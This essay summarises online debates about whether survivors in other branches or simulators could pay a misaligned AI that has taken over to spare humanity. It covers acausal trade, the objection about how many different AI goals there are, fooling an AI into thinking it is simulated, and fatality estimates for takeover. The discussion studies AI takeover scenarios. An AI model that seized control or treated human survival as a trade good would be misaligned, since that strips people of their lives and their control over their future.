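Civilisations that keep control of their AIs and want to trade for the lives of people in branches where an AI took over would have to work out what that AI wants. In the comments on his 2022 post, Soares pointed out that AIs with different goals would take over in different branches. Paperclippers might win in 1% of them, AIs that want giant gold obelisks in another 1%, and so on through a very long list. An AI that wants obelisks gains nothing from a planet of paperclips, so the survivors would need to know exactly what had killed everyone else, and they would struggle to find out.

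In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quetzal_rainbow supposed that describing what a misaligned AI wants takes 100 bits, meaning the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. That allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possible AIs, and paying ten planets to each would take about 10^31 planets. By the commenter's figures, the observable universe holds enough matter for about 10^30 Earths, so survivors who spent all of it could pay about one AI in thirteen. Even if the survivors' branches had as much measure as the AI's, an AI that gave up one planet could expect only about 0.8 of a planet in return. (The commenter put 2^100 at 10^33, which makes the offer look nearly a thousand times worse, but the AI should refuse either way.) The survivors can also reach only a small part of the observable universe. Ord's figures imply about 1.5 × 10^21 stars within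 reach. If each has one planet, the survivors could pay ten planets to every possible AI only if describing what an AI wants took no more than about 67 bits.

### Paying one AI at random

Matolcsi answered that the survivors in each branch can "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay only the AI that comes up. Because the wheel is quantum, it lands differently in different branches, so every kind of AI gets paid in some of them.

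As before, let w be the ratio of the measure of the survivors' branches to the measure of the branches where an AI won, and let B be the number of planets the survivors give in return. Suppose that AIs wanting obelisks make up a fraction q of the winners. If each gives up one planet to spare people, together they lose q planets per unit measure of the branches where an AI won. If the wheel matches the real frequencies, the survivors devote their B planets to obelisks in a fraction q of their own branches, so these AIs gain q × w × B. The q cancels, so the deal is good for them whenever wB is greater than 1, just as it would be if every AI wanted paperclips. A longer list of goals doesn't change this, because the wheel picks each goal less often by the same factor that AIs with that goal become rarer.

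Matolcsi thought the survivors could learn the frequencies by simulating the creation of misaligned AIs and seeing what they want. He was a little worried that he had the argument wrong, because acausal reasoning is hard. If so, he would go back to his original proposal, in which an AI only has to believe it is probably in a simulation run by humans. Greenblatt thought the argument didn't need parallel branches if the AI follows something like updateless decision theory and starts from reasonable probabilities.

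Another commenter, avturchin, compared the wheel to an attempt to resurrect a dead person by filling a computer file with quantum random numbers. The file will almost certainly describe somebody else. But if people in enough branches try it, their failed attempts will resurrect each other's dead, and everyone will be resurrected somewhere. On this view, the survivors can ignore the number of possible AIs and consider only how likely humans are to align their AI. avturchin put that at 10%, give or take a factor of ten, which would mean trading about ten planets of paperclips for each planet of people.

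A payer may know what an AI wants and still be unable to provide it. Matolcsi wouldn't mind if an AI filled its ten planets with rats on heroin, but he worried that training on human data would give an AI strong wishes about people or other creatures that can suffer. If it loved fox-hunting, he would offer it 30 planets on condition that it hunted robot foxes with no feelings. It might also want to do something terrible to the particular humans in its world, and lose interest if it learned that they were actors. He expected to find a compromise with most AIs, but one that saw no chance of an acceptable deal might destroy Earth even if it thought it was in a simulation.

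### The entropy objection

The q cancels only if the wheel matches reality, and Soares doubted that it could. Distant survivors would know roughly what a doomed human civilisation looks like, but he thought they would struggle to tell the civilisations that really occur, in branches with appreciable measure, from the many more that only look plausible.

He compared this to a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 molecules, that starts in the corner of a box and spreads through it for a very long time. You can measure the temperature and pressure and write down a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but if you ran the physics backwards from that arrangement, the gas would almost never return to the corner. Starting the simulation ten minutes earlier barely helps because the gas had already spread out by then, so you would have to start from the corner.

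Even if the gas has only doubled its volume, each of its 6 × 10^23 molecules could be in either half, so for every arrangement that could have come from the smaller space, there are 2 to the power of 6 × 10^23 that look just as plausible. Entropy measures how broad a spread of possibilities is, and the guess has 6 × 10^23 more bits of it than the truth. Soares thought that survivors trying to guess which civilisations had fallen might have to simulate much of the quantum multiverse from the big bang onwards to avoid the same problem.

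If the survivors' guess is N bits too broad, only about one payment in 2^N reaches the right AI, and wB has to be greater than 2^N instead of 1. Soares imagined that one civilisation in a billion is as competent as dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional world, and that each of these picks one of the billion dead civilisations by tossing 30 quantum coins and spends a millionth of its universe on saving it. If every payment reached the right AI, the offer would be worth 10^-15 of a universe to each AI, or more than a million stars. But he thought it generous to suppose that survivors who spent a ten-millionth of their universe on improving their guess would get within 50 bits. At 50 bits, the offer falls to about a billionth of a star, and the survivors couldn't buy one star even with their whole universe. He thought they could easily be off by 1,000 bits, which would make their offer worthless.

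The gas comparison probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The payers only need to know how common each goal is among AIs that take over, because a paperclipper values a paperclip no matter whose takeover the payers had in mind. Errors about the rest of the history wouldn't matter. If the payers thought paperclippers were half as common as they really are, N for a paperclipper would be 1. N could still be large if AIs' goals are strange and depend on small accidents of training, which is quite possible.

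### The puzzle of the two AIs

Matolcsi couldn't see how the objection applied to simulations, where the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble any real one. He offered a puzzle in which there is no multiverse and there are only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One lives in the real world and the other in a simulation that aliens run in another galaxy, and neither can tell which it is. God tells them both all this and adds that if the simulated AI gives up a planet, it will get ten real ones, but if the real AI gives one up, it will get nothing in return.

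Each AI has an even chance of gaining ten planets or losing one, so giving up the planet gains it 4.5 planets on average. Matolcsi expected both AIs to give it up. The aliens would then have changed what the real AI did without knowing anything about that AI.

Soares thought the puzzle's trick was that God announces there are only two AIs, which suggests that they are about equally real. An actual AI would have to work that out for itself. If it gives a probability of p to being in a real branch that grew from the big bang, he argued, it should give only about p × 2^-N to being in a simulation, because the simulators had 2^N histories to choose from and probably didn't choose this one. With N at 20, that is about one chance in a million of gaining ten planets, against a near certainty of losing one. The simulators could offset this by running 2^N simulations, but then they wouldn't have enough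 resources to reward all the AIs.

Habryka gave a similar answer. He thought an AI with good starting probabilities could tell whether it was the kind of AI that would exist in the real world. Soares and Matolcsi both rejected that part because the simulators would not use any AI that could tell.

Matolcsi replied that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It can't calculate which histories really follow from the big bang, so if its own world is real, that should surprise it by the same factor of 2^-N. In his example, evolved life aligns its AI in half of all branches, and each successful civilisation runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Every 100 branches then contain 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so an AI that knows only that it is young and that its makers live on one planet should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation.

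The AI then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one maker is Sam Altman. Some of these facts may be very rare in real histories, but the AI doesn't know which. It should find each fact equally surprising whether its world is real or simulated, so the odds stay at two to one.

The commenter dxu thought this was wrong for a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced what it sees. It halves its trust in a program for each extra bit of length. A program that puts the AI in the real world has to describe the quantum multiverse and pick out a branch. A program that puts it in a simulation has to do that and then find the simulation inside the branch, so it is longer. More programs may lead to simulations than to the real world, but dxu argued that this doesn't make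 up for their length, because simulations run much later, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from and few contain a civilisation running this exact simulation.

Matolcsi thought the two descriptions were equally long. One gives a branch, the planet Earth, and a time and place on it. The other gives a branch, the planet where the simulators keep their server, and a time and place in the simulated world. Soares, who endorsed dxu's argument, agreed that this would be true if the simulators had only one possible simulation to run. But they have 2^N to choose from, he argued, so the second description needs N more bits to specify which one.

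But a young AI can't run Solomonoff's procedure, so Soares had to explain why it should trust the answer anyway. He compared the question to an old puzzle about the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's theory, in which a mind might form by chance with false memories of an orderly past. Looking around can't rule this out. But it explains nothing, because you would have to specify every detail of what the mind sees, whereas "13 billion years down one branch from the big bang" is a short description. So the AI should assume that its past is orderly, even though it can't check. Soares admitted that this step felt like a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack", since nobody has a theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should weigh explanations it can't compute.

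The two sides largely had different kinds of AI in mind. An ideal reasoner could calculate how common its own history is among real histories, and would notice if the simulators had been guessing. Matolcsi's AI has to rely on guesses no better than the simulators'. His description seems closer to the relevant case, since his proposal is aimed at an AI that has only just taken over.

However, a young AI's limits could also prevent the trade. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant payers. If the payers know their decisions won't affect what it does then, they have no reason to pay.

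### The $100 bet

By this point Matolcsi had lost hope that either of them would convince the other. He offered Soares a $100 bet, to be settled by one or three judges they both trusted, who would read either the thread or a four-paragraph summary. Soares agreed to bet that most of a panel of three would side with his spoilered answer. While they were working out the terms in private, Matolcsi convinced Soares on two points, so the bet never went to judges. Soares then posted his concessions.

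- The simulators' guesses need not be any broader than reality in a way that matters. Simulations take place inside real branches, so they are part of reality too. The simulators could even avoid guessing, by watching real planets in their own territory where life had evolved and waiting until someone there was about to launch a misaligned AI. Soares noted that there may be no such planets and that hiding from their inhabitants may not be cheap, but there could be worlds where it works, and that was enough for Matolcsi's argument.
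- Even if the guesses are far too broad, AIs should accept the offer as long as the simulations are convincing. AIs that accept end up controlling more of the multiverse between them, so each can expect to control more. This assumes that an AI can't tell which case it is in, and can't predict some difference between the goals of simulated AIs and real ones.

He said that his guess about the survivors' remaining uncertainty had been wrong, and that his claim that simulators need to concentrate their efforts on sufficiently real AIs was "straightforwardly incorrect". He still did not think that simulations were useful or that the scheme would give people a good future, and he still believed it amounted to nearby aliens buying people from the AI that had conquered them.

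Matolcsi thanked him and recommended betting to anyone stuck in a debate that seems endless. He thought the private discussion had been much more productive than the comments because claims had to be written clearly enough for judges.

dxu wasn't persuaded by the first concession. If the simulators' guesses cover a vast number of histories, they can run only a few of them, so most of those histories don't exist anywhere, even as simulations. A Solomonoff inductor in a real history could work out that no simulator had happened to run that exact one, and conclude that it wasn't in a simulation. dxu granted that this requires telling a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no limited mind can do, but still thought the ideal reasoner was the right model, and was open to hearing why it wasn't.

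Soares partly agreed. He thought it would be fairly hard in practice to fool a superintelligence, unless the simulators interfered heavily with its checks on its own reasoning. Such interference would strain the trade and come close to being a threat. If the simulators couldn't fool it, they could buy far less, except from AIs that arose on real planets in their territory. This weakens the second concession, which depends on convincing simulations, though Matolcsi had proposed convincing only AIs that were not yet much smarter than people. Soares thought the question hardly mattered, because the simulators could still deal with AIs on nearby planets.

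### Selling people to nearby aliens

Soares had proposed this simplification before the bet. When Matolcsi suggested letting life evolve on a distant planet and watching it from space, Soares replied that the watchers needn't hide. They could ask every AI they met whether it had kept a copy of the people who made it, and offer a star for the copy if it had.

He compared the two plans in stars. In the hidden version, the AI gives its makers one star, and the watchers then appear and give the AI two. In the open version, the watchers pay the AI one star for its makers and give the makers another star to live on. Either way, the AI gains one star, its makers get one, and the watchers lose two.

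This version needs much less theory. The buyers can ask the AI what it wants instead of guessing its goals. The AI doesn't have to believe that it is in a simulation or care about other branches, and even a follower of causal decision theory would keep a copy of its makers if it expected to meet a buyer. But the trade requires buyers within reach, and Matolcsi estimates that expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away. He still wanted to run some artificial simulations, so that the AI would have some reason to spare people even if it eventually found no friendly aliens.

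Matolcsi's version also requires the AI to leave people alive on Earth, whereas an AI that means to sell mind-states can scan everyone's brain and then use the planet for something else. Whether a person whose mind-state is sold has survived is a separate question, but this AI would avoid most of the delay that gives an AI reason not to spare Earth.

Soares also thought the sale made it easier to see why the result would probably be "weird rather than nice". Some buyers would want to give people a good life, as he hoped humans would do for aliens if they reached the stars, but others would have alien reasons for wanting them. He didn't think most kind buyers would be honouring a bargain. When humans say they would rescue a species that its own AI had killed, they don't usually make this conditional on that species being willing to do the same for them. That suggests the wish comes from kindness,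 and that what happens to us would depend heavily on what particular aliens happen to like. But he conceded that the share of aliens who would buy people because of an agreement was not vanishingly small, though his earlier arguments had implied that it was. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than a trade to save people, but thought insurance schemes had a reasonable chance of mattering too.

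### Rival offers

Other bidders might want the AI to do something else. Soares expected most of them to be AIs in other doomed branches rather than simulators. One of these AIs might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper in our branch turned its last planet into staples. Its branch might also have more measure than the branches of the humans who want to save us.

Matolcsi had listed a similar worry. If too many kinds of simulator have reasons to run a world like ours, an AI might give up trying to please any of them and do what it wanted, or obey whichever seemed most likely. He thought it unlikely that many other simulators would be as plausible as a successful humanity. But *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, a post from November 2024, tells a story in which a reasoner deciding between humans and an alien enemy concludes that the enemy's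 values are probably more common across the multiverse, and so expects simulators to reward decisions that favour the enemy. The reasoner adds that it could have been the other way round.

TsviBT thought that some rivals might be far richer than humans because they came first. Suppose that, starting from the Triassic, the crocodile's ancient relatives had a 20% chance of evolving into a civilisation that aligned its AI. If humans evolve in 5% of all the branches since then, and align their AI in only 0.01% of all the branches, that civilisation has 2,000 times as much to offer as humans do. An AI that realised this might find out what the richest group wanted before considering anyone else. TsviBT acknowledged that an AI on Earth could predict humans more easily, since it has humans to study. But once an AI is willing to trade with hypothetical humans, learning to trade with hypothetical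 crocodiles might be a fairly small step.

A richer rival doesn't necessarily outbid a poorer one, though, because an AI can accept both offers. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can give up one planet for the crocodiles and another for the humans, and should do so if each deal gains it more than it loses. Greenblatt made the general point for AIs that have a sensible decision theory and value resources roughly in proportion to their amount. The number of simulators with other interests doesn't matter if the total resources that everyone in the multiverse devotes to saving existing intelligent life, weighted by measure, are greater than what AIs lose by sparing it.

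That total could be large. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources and cares a lot about not being exterminated. Even if it controls only a thousandth, he thought it could prevent the worst slaughter using a small share of its resources. If it spent a millionth of that thousandth, the fund would be 10^-9 of all resources. That is five times what an AI would lose by waiting a year if no aliens were nearby, but a thirtieth of what it would lose if aliens were 100 million light years away on all sides.

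The offers conflict if someone wants Earth itself, or wants a different fate for the people on it. Matolcsi expected few such bidders, because many humans would offer far more for Earth than would a distant AI with no attachment to it. Such AIs would do better to trade with each other, for example by making objects that serve as both paperclips and corkscrews, and those trades needn't affect Earth.

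Greenblatt could imagine aliens outbidding everyone else because they would spend a huge share of their wealth on performing rituals on a conquered planet's original inhabitants, but he was sceptical that this would happen often. If the AI had stored people's minds, it could also sell the same copy to several buyers, so one buyer's purchase wouldn't stop another from giving those people a good life. He thought that eventually running the copies should take far less than 10^-25 of the universe. But those people might not want strangers to use their copies in rituals, even if other copies of them were living happily elsewhere.

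## Deciding whether the winners would pay and what they would buy

Soares suspected that humans who kept control of their AI would prefer to keep their planets, even if they knew exactly what an AI in another branch wanted and could easily provide it. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares guessed that one big universe is "more than twice as Fun as two small universes", using "Fun" to mean whatever makes a future worth having. His example was that two people have more fun in the same room than alone in separate rooms. If he is right, the winners would lose more by giving up planets at home than they would gain by saving an Earth elsewhere.

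Even people who value planets in proportion to their number should refuse the trade, because a paperclipper that values them the same way accepts only if it gains planets, and every planet it gains is one that humans lose. TsviBT suggested that the two sides can trade only on differences in what they value. Suppose an AI were torturing simulated humans to learn something, and could learn almost as much from simulations without suffering. Giving it a planet to switch would help both sides. But if both sides just want matter, one side's gain is the other's loss, and arranging the deal uses up some of the matter. The winners will therefore give up planets only if they care about Earth far more than about an average planet.

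Some people would clearly be nearly satisfied with a small share of the universe. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post thought his guess was wildly wrong, and said that a tiny fraction of the reachable universe would bring their own values close to their maximum. They considered two rooms with a trillion people each practically as good as one room with two trillion, because nobody can know more than a couple of hundred people well. They would rather have a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including their loved ones, than a 1% chance of anything at all and a 99% chance of extinction.

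Another commenter replied that this confuses how much you would enjoy meeting people with whether it is good that they exist. You wouldn't want a stranger on another planet to be tortured for thousands of years, even if you could never travel there. The first commenter answered that people can only pay attention to so many others, so they feel about the same about saving a million lives as about saving a billion. That seems right about how people feel today, but the winners would have had a very long time to reconsider, and Soares granted that he was quite unsure what humanity's values would look like at that scale.

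### How few people it would take

Matolcsi admits that his trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being. But he doesn't need everyone to agree, because people who want to save other Earths could use their own resources. He adds that a future where nobody disagrees with total utilitarianism, or where those who disagree aren't free to act on their views, doesn't sound very glorious to him.

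To show how few people would need to pay, he supposed that the 8 billion people now alive divide the reachable universe equally. He doesn't expect exactly that, but thinks it might be a decent model. He estimated that an AI loses at most one part in 100 million by waiting a year, which equals the combined share of 80 people. He noted that the real number would be somewhat higher, since humans may keep control in less than half of the branches and the AI should come out clearly ahead.

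With the factor of three that his figure leaves out, the number is 240 people. If humans keep control in only a tenth of the measure, each winning branch has to pay for nine losing ones, and the number rises to about 2,200. With no aliens nearby, 15 would be enough. Each of these people would have to give up everything they own, but 2.2 million people, only about one person in 3,700, could raise as much as the 2,200 by giving a thousandth each.

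The assumption about equal shares matters more than any of these corrections. If a single government owned the reachable universe, or an AI managed it according to some average of everyone's values, 2,200 people who wanted to save other Earths would have no planets of their own to give and would have to persuade everyone else.

### Promises to a later self

Matolcsi wanted to promise in advance to pay, because he didn't trust his later self to want to. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, so giving up a sliver of the universe to prevent it seemed an obviously good deal. A million years after a happy outcome, he would be looking at ten attractive planets and feeling no fear. He worried that if he promised only to think carefully about paying, his later self would do so and conclude that he was a total utilitarian after all.

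In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Shlegeris advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would go ahead if the scheme still seemed good once superintelligence had arrived. Shlegeris thought that acausal trade was potentially very scary and that strong promises were unnecessary. Wei Dai doubted that a strong promise was possible, since nothing people do today would bind them after superintelligence arrives. He thought this greatly weakened Matolcsi's argument, because nobody knows whether the winners will pay. avturchin answered that a young AI wouldn't know either. If it put the chance at one half, it would still take the deal, since an even chance of ten planets is worth more than the one planet it gives up.

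Wei Dai compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he is ever rich, then ignores the vow as an adult. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known a few adults who kept promises of this kind, though he wouldn't believe most people who made one. Matolcsi thought the example supported his view, because a child who had solemnly promised only a hundred-millionth of his future fortune would usually keep his word, and the winners are being asked for no more than that.

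For a billionaire, a hundred-millionth is $10. Wei Dai replied that the amount seems trivial only because of what we use money for today. Most of our spending is a means to something else, and the best opportunities run out, so each extra dollar does less good than the last. That wouldn't be true of future utilitarians who turn resources directly into the things they value. By Ord's figures, a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 150 galaxies, and those utilitarians would value each one as much as the first. Matolcsi's version of the vow therefore works if his later self has roughly his current values, but not in the case he was worried about.

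Greenblatt thought that promising in advance matters only if you care more about your own universe than about others and follow evidential decision theory, which picks the act you would be gladdest to learn you had done. People who don't favor their own universe can simply pay when the time comes. Followers of causal decision theory don't care whether their promise is linked to the promises of distant strangers, and followers of updateless decision theory will pay without having promised. He later thought that a binding, well-specified commitment might also make up for a young AI's weakness at predicting distant payers, though it would save us only if aliens or humans in other branches had made similar commitments.

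Matolcsi settled on a weaker promise. He agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to handle blackmail between distant parties. He still promised that if humanity wins and he is there to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. He will then argue for something like his scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it, provided that no unforeseen objection has turned up and the only sacrifice is leaving a small fraction of the universe unused. He invited others who feared dying from AI to post similar vague promises, so that a future AI could see they were serious. These promises bind nobody, but they give an AI some evidence of what people wanted in 2024, which could matter if some of those people are among the winners.

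### What the planets would buy

Matolcsi also published how many planets he would give for different outcomes. He would give the full ten if the AI left people alive and free on Earth, so that the next generation could grow up and have children. He would give two if only some human population survived permanently in freedom. He would also give only two if the AI killed everyone but scanned their brains and ran the copies in a virtual world, provided that his superintelligent advisers told him the copies had experiences like ours. He would add ten more planets for improvements that he later approved of and that Earth's inhabitants didn't really object to, such as ending animal suffering.

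He thinks a request like this avoids the problem of describing the ideal future to a machine, because it doesn't ask for one. Other payers might ask for something else. Soares wondered whether the inhuman aliens in an insurance pool would be good at buying what humans want. They might buy everyone freedom and a budget of wishes, a danger he also saw in a slightly kind AI.

The debaters had at least four outcomes in mind when they talked about people surviving:

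| Outcome | What happens to the people now alive | What the AI gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Living on | They stay on Earth or move to a habitat | Some land and sunlight, plus any delay |
| Scan and revival | Their bodies die, and the AI runs copies later | Storage, then a little computing power |
| Sale to aliens | Their bodies die, and a buyer may run the copies | Storage until a buyer appears |
| Rescue simulation | Their bodies die, and strangers far away recreate them | Nothing |

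An AI has a strong reason to prefer the second outcome to the first. Keeping only scans avoids most of the delay, but Greenblatt noted that people obviously don't want that. Habryka thought an AI might quickly scan people's brains and revive humanity a few years later, but would be surprised if it left people alive throughout. avturchin suggested a compromise in which the AI moves everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tons, about 125 tons per person, and turns another planet into a new Earth a few thousand years later. This would still delay the AI, because it would have to build the station before it could use Earth freely.

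Matolcsi's list doesn't reflect this. He would pay eight more planets for living people than for scans, but an AI that waited a year to keep people alive would lose about three galaxies even with no aliens around, or some 300 billion planets if every star has one. An AI offered this list would scan everybody and take the two planets. Elsewhere in the post, Matolcsi does say that the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose by the delay and offer significantly more. To buy ordinary life on Earth, they would have to make that larger payment only to AIs that didn't settle for scans.

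Whether a scan counts as survival depends on what makes someone the same person over time. A copy that wakes up later may be you if memory and character are enough, but it is somebody else if identity requires the continuity of a living body. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post noted that payers who think the living body matters have a reason to pay for living people and not only for stored minds.

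Soares thinks people are very strict about who counts as the same person. A friend of his tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, and lost. The friend mourned that a different person, in the other branch, would get to eat it, even though the two had been one person seconds earlier. Soares therefore objected to comforting people with the thought that someone with their genes and childhood, whose history split from theirs many years ago, will wake up in a simulation chamber and learn that aliens rescued them. He conceded that this claim is easier to defend than the claim that people here will live, but he didn't think it was honest to describe it as not really dying.

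### Why not save people at home

If copying people counts as saving them, the winners may not need to trade with any AI. TsviBT asked what Matolcsi's plan adds to a much simpler one, in which aligned AIs simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to die from any cause, copy them out and give them a place to live. Soares had raised the same question about the insurance pool, and thought that working out which civilisation to recreate may be no harder than working out what its AI wanted. Habryka thought it would be much easier to recreate Earth as a reserve in the universe he controlled, like the theme park in *Westworld*. He wasn't sure he would want to spend his bargaining power on preventing extinction anywhere else.

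Another commenter suspected that Matolcsi's wish made no sense on any consistent set of values. If you want at least one Earth society to continue, it already does in the branches where humans win, without your paying anybody. If you want as many as possible, you would create lots of them instead of preserving one per misaligned AI, and you wouldn't stop at a billion years. The commenter guessed that people feel deep down that only one copy of them exists, while believing a theory in which there are many.

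Matolcsi thought this was probably right, and said that arguments like it had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the previous year. But he thought of his moral views as a parliament in which common-sense views still held far more than one seat in a hundred million, and he was willing to give them a few planets. He also expected every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent.

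The dilemma leaves out the common concern for particular people. A new Earth full of strangers would not console someone who doesn't want their friends and their friends' children to die. Greenblatt thought the most natural extension of common sense is to care about the one real universe. On that view, a trade can save real lives, but simulating happy Earths saves nobody. He also thought most people would find it normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued us, and would see no point in running simulations for the purpose.

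Soares also used the rescue simulations to cast doubt on the trade. He argued that if the thought of distant strangers recreating you doesn't feel very real or relevant, their payments may not feel very real to the AI that is about to kill you. After a car crash, for example, you expect to wake up injured, if at all, and not in somebody's rescue simulation, though nothing strictly rules that out. An AI that hears humanity has insurance might toss quantum coins and let people live on in only a tiny fraction of its branches.

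Payers could prevent the coin-tossing by paying in proportion to the measure of the branches where people live. A paperclipper that gained from sparing people in one branch would then gain from sparing them in all branches. But this works only if the payers care about the people in every branch, because payers who just want humanity to continue somewhere have no reason to pay for more than the tiny fraction.

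### Whether it is a reason to worry less

Habryka accepted that trades between branches could work, and for years had described them as a multiplier on humanity's success. Humans can trade only what they win in the branches where they align their AI. He concluded that the arguments don't change how outcomes rank, and he couldn't see how they would change what anyone should do now. In his view, people should still try to control as much of the future as possible, and can bargain with it afterwards. He read Soares's 2022 post as saying that if you are pessimistic about alignment, game theory should not make you any less so.

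Matolcsi largely agreed about priorities. But how much the multiplier matters depends on what you want from the future. Suppose the winners give up one part in ten million of what they own, the amount Matolcsi thought people could raise, and saving Earth in one losing branch takes 3 parts in 100 million. Each winning branch can then save a little over three losing ones, so if humans keep control in at least 23% of the measure, they can save Earth in all the rest.

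For someone who only wants the people now alive to live out their lives, the value of alignment work then changes sharply at 23%. Below that, the trade makes the work more valuable, because each additional winning branch saves its own people and those of three others. Above it, an additional winning branch saves nobody who wouldn't have lived anyway. For someone who cares mainly about what humanity does with the reachable universe, going from 25% to 35% is an enormous gain with or without the trade. Habryka is in the second group. Greenblatt said he mostly is too, but he thought these arguments should make people with common-sense moral views somewhat less worried about AI takeover.

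### What to tell the public

That left the question of whether it is accurate to tell people that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Matolcsi objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky warn people that AI will very probably kill their children. He argued that if their real objection to his plan is that the winners would rather spend the planets on something else, they should say so when they give this warning. They should add that humanity could make those deaths much less likely by setting aside a billionth of its future resources, but that they themselves would prefer to keep their options open. He respects utilitarians who say openly that they care mainly about the long-run future, but he thinks they lose the right to appeal to anyone's feelings about children.

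Habryka answered with a parody. He would promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his resources on simulating early Earths that survive, and then declare that nobody may say AI will kill us all, because almost everyone who seems to be on an early Earth is in one of his simulations. He could win any argument this way. If someone predicted sudden AI progress, he could promise to simulate Earths where it was slow.

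Greenblatt replied that he expects these trades to change what AIs do in the real universe. That answers the parody, because Habryka's simulated Earths would do nothing for the original Earth. It doesn't answer Habryka's second complaint, that it was foolish to tell people about such rescues before they understood that needing one would already be a gigantic atrocity. "The AI will leave you alone" sounds mild, but in his view an AI that won would take apart everything familiar to people and rebuild it for its own purposes, whatever it then did with the people.

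Greenblatt suggested saying that a takeover would probably kill billions of people, and that it would be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't. He had adapted this from a statement by Christiano that Matolcsi also liked. Habryka objected that it was wrong by orders of magnitude, because a few billion deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, whereas losing humanity's whole future is much closer to extinction. He thought most ordinary people would agree. Greenblatt then added that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future, and compared it to an invasion by hostile aliens whose values we might not even recognise. He wasn't sure that most people would share Habryka's sense of scale if humans kept Earth and the solar system. Carl Shulman suggested testing how readers understood such arguments by polling language models that imitate people.

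Matolcsi would also emphasize takeover, because people dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them anyway, and the claim that AIs will take over is easier to defend than the claim that they will kill everyone. He thinks it is still truthful to say that many children may die, since the fighting could be very violent and his plan might fail.

Soares said he was often happy to add that aliens might buy our stored minds, but he wasn't willing to add it every time. He compared this to telling people to wear a seat belt so they don't die in a crash, and having to mention each time that death may be impossible if some exotic theory of immortality is true. The comparison is fair if a trade that spares people is about as unlikely as that theory. Greenblatt's suggested wording assumes that such a trade is far more likely. He also thought an AI might spare people out of slight kindness, which requires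 no exotic theory.

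## Comparing the probabilities each side stated

Whether a warning about AI should mention trade depends on how likely trade is to save anyone. Several debaters estimated this probability or related ones, but their numbers aren't directly comparable. Some are probabilities that billions of people die, and others are probabilities that everyone does. Only some are conditional on a takeover. Two of the highest are one person's report of what someone else believes.

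### Figures from 2023 and 2024

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. He hadn't thought about it much, because he found the risk unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and because he also cared about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people die.

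Assuming a misaligned takeover, another commenter in that thread gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that in that case it would kill everyone. Someone asked why the first number was so high, given the commenter's own arguments against it. The commenter replied that it felt more like a third that day, and later cut it to 20%. Such a large change in one person's answer to the same question suggests that the other figures aren't firm either.

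| Who | When | Event | Assuming | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Billions die | A takeover | About 50% |
| Commenter | 2023 | Over 99% of people die | A misaligned takeover | 50%, later 20% |
| Same commenter | 2023 | Everyone dies | A misaligned takeover | 33% at first |
| Same commenter | Later edit | Over half of people die | A misaligned takeover | 40% |
| Matolcsi | 2024 | Everyone dies | Left open | Argues against "more than 80%" |
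| Greenblatt | 2024 | Takeover | Nothing | 35% |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | Everyone you know dies | A takeover | Unsure that it is above 50% |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | Insurance matters | His own odds of doom | 35% |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | Insurance matters | Soares's odds of doom | 20% |
| Another commenter | 2024 | Insurance saves people | A takeover | 30%, with 15% and 10% for related routes |
| Soares, according to Greenblatt | 2024 | Takeover | Nothing | 85% |
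| Soares and Yudkowsky, according to Matolcsi | 2024 | AI kills your children | Left open | Over 90% |
| Soares | 2024 | Oblivion | An intelligence explosion | His top suggestion, with no figure |

Greenblatt called his estimate for insurance a "wild guess". It falls from 35% to 20% when he uses Soares's odds of doom, because fewer civilisations would then be able to make the trade.

The 85% and 90% figures are other people's accounts of Soares's view. Carl Shulman had similarly complained in 2023 that Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences, with near certainty, that AI would kill us all. In these threads Soares mostly ranked outcomes without giving them numbers, and none of his statements quoted here includes a probability for trade. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he suggested that people wondering what to expect after an intelligence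 explosion should expect "oblivion". He added that anyone who insisted that nobody can experience death should expect something weird, because many beings might bid for a copy of them and few would be their friends. In 2023 he had given a "low probability" to humanity living on in the solar system with primitive technology, and he saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't pass through something he would call death.

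### Greenblatt's estimate of 2025

Greenblatt published a fuller estimate, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in September 2025, when people were discussing Soares and Yudkowsky's book. He had begun it to explain why he expected many more deaths than somebody else did, but it also answered the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He called it low-effort and very speculative. It assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and considers three ways people might then die.

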